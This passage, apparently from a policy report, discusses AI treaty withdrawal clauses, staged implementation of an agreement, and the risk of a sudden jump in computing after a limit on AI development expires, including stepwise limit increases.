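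Both plans allow a country to withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Finke intends this mainly for the case where a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The notice period is four months, which is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far, so members could respond before the outsider overtook them. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed.

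Four months' notice is short if the country leaving is the United States or China, because it could resume restricted work as soon as the notice ended. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a departing country to first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The country would also still face protective actions after it left. They acknowledge that this goes beyond earlier treaties. A superpower that had decided to race would be unlikely to surrender its chips first, so the clause would mostly restrain weaker members.

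Their draft would also start in stages. In their example, the two presidents first make a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The countries then set up secure communication channels, make yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems and give advance notice of major training runs. Next, they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them before the full agreement takes effect. In the last two stages, they work on the safety problems and then build superintelligence together with the safeguards.

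The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 belong to the first two stages. Scher and colleagues give no dates for the rest.

### The jump after the limit ends

If a limit restricts AI but lets companies keep buying chips, lifting it could cause a sudden jump in the computing power used for AI. A company whose chips tripled every year would have 243 times as many after five years. Without a limit, it would have used each increase as it came, and its staff would have had time to notice problems. If the limit expired all at once, the company could use all of its chips for research or training within weeks. This risk is especially high with a narrow limit, because customers would keep paying for new chips throughout.

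A known expiry date makes the problem worse. Finke warns that companies confident the limit would not be renewed could spend its last months preparing to speed up. They might write training code, collect data and reserve chips without breaking any rule, and each would have to assume its rivals were doing the same.

Gan notes that the AI Futures Project and Bostrom both warn about unused computing power after a pause. In Gan's own model, the faster progress after an early pause does not by itself add to the danger, because a company that moves twice as fast spends half as long at each risky stage. This assumes that the risk per month rises only in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly risk, catching up is more dangerous than steady progress. That seems likely when people have to review what the agents are doing, since buying more chips doesn't make reviewers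 faster.

The jump might be smaller than the number of chips implies. AI Impacts doubts that developers would fully catch up, because AI progress helps produce more progress and a pause interrupts that process. Engineers would also have no experience running models at the new scale. Historical evidence is of little use here. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a commenter examined naval tonnage and found apparent catch-up growth in the US Navy between the world wars, and perhaps in Italy's, but not in the other great powers' fleets. The approach of another war could explain that growth even without the naval treaties.

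Raising the limit in steps, as Finke envisages, would reduce the risk. If regulators tripled the permitted computing every six months, companies would need two and a half years to bring a 243-fold stock into full use. Under a limit on automated research, regulators could raise the amount of computing that agents may use to improve frontier models, and check after each increase that people could still follow the work. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a similar end to the standoff they describe, with states jointly supervising slow automated research. Companies would have to accept that inspectors might refuse the next increase even after the chips for it were installed.
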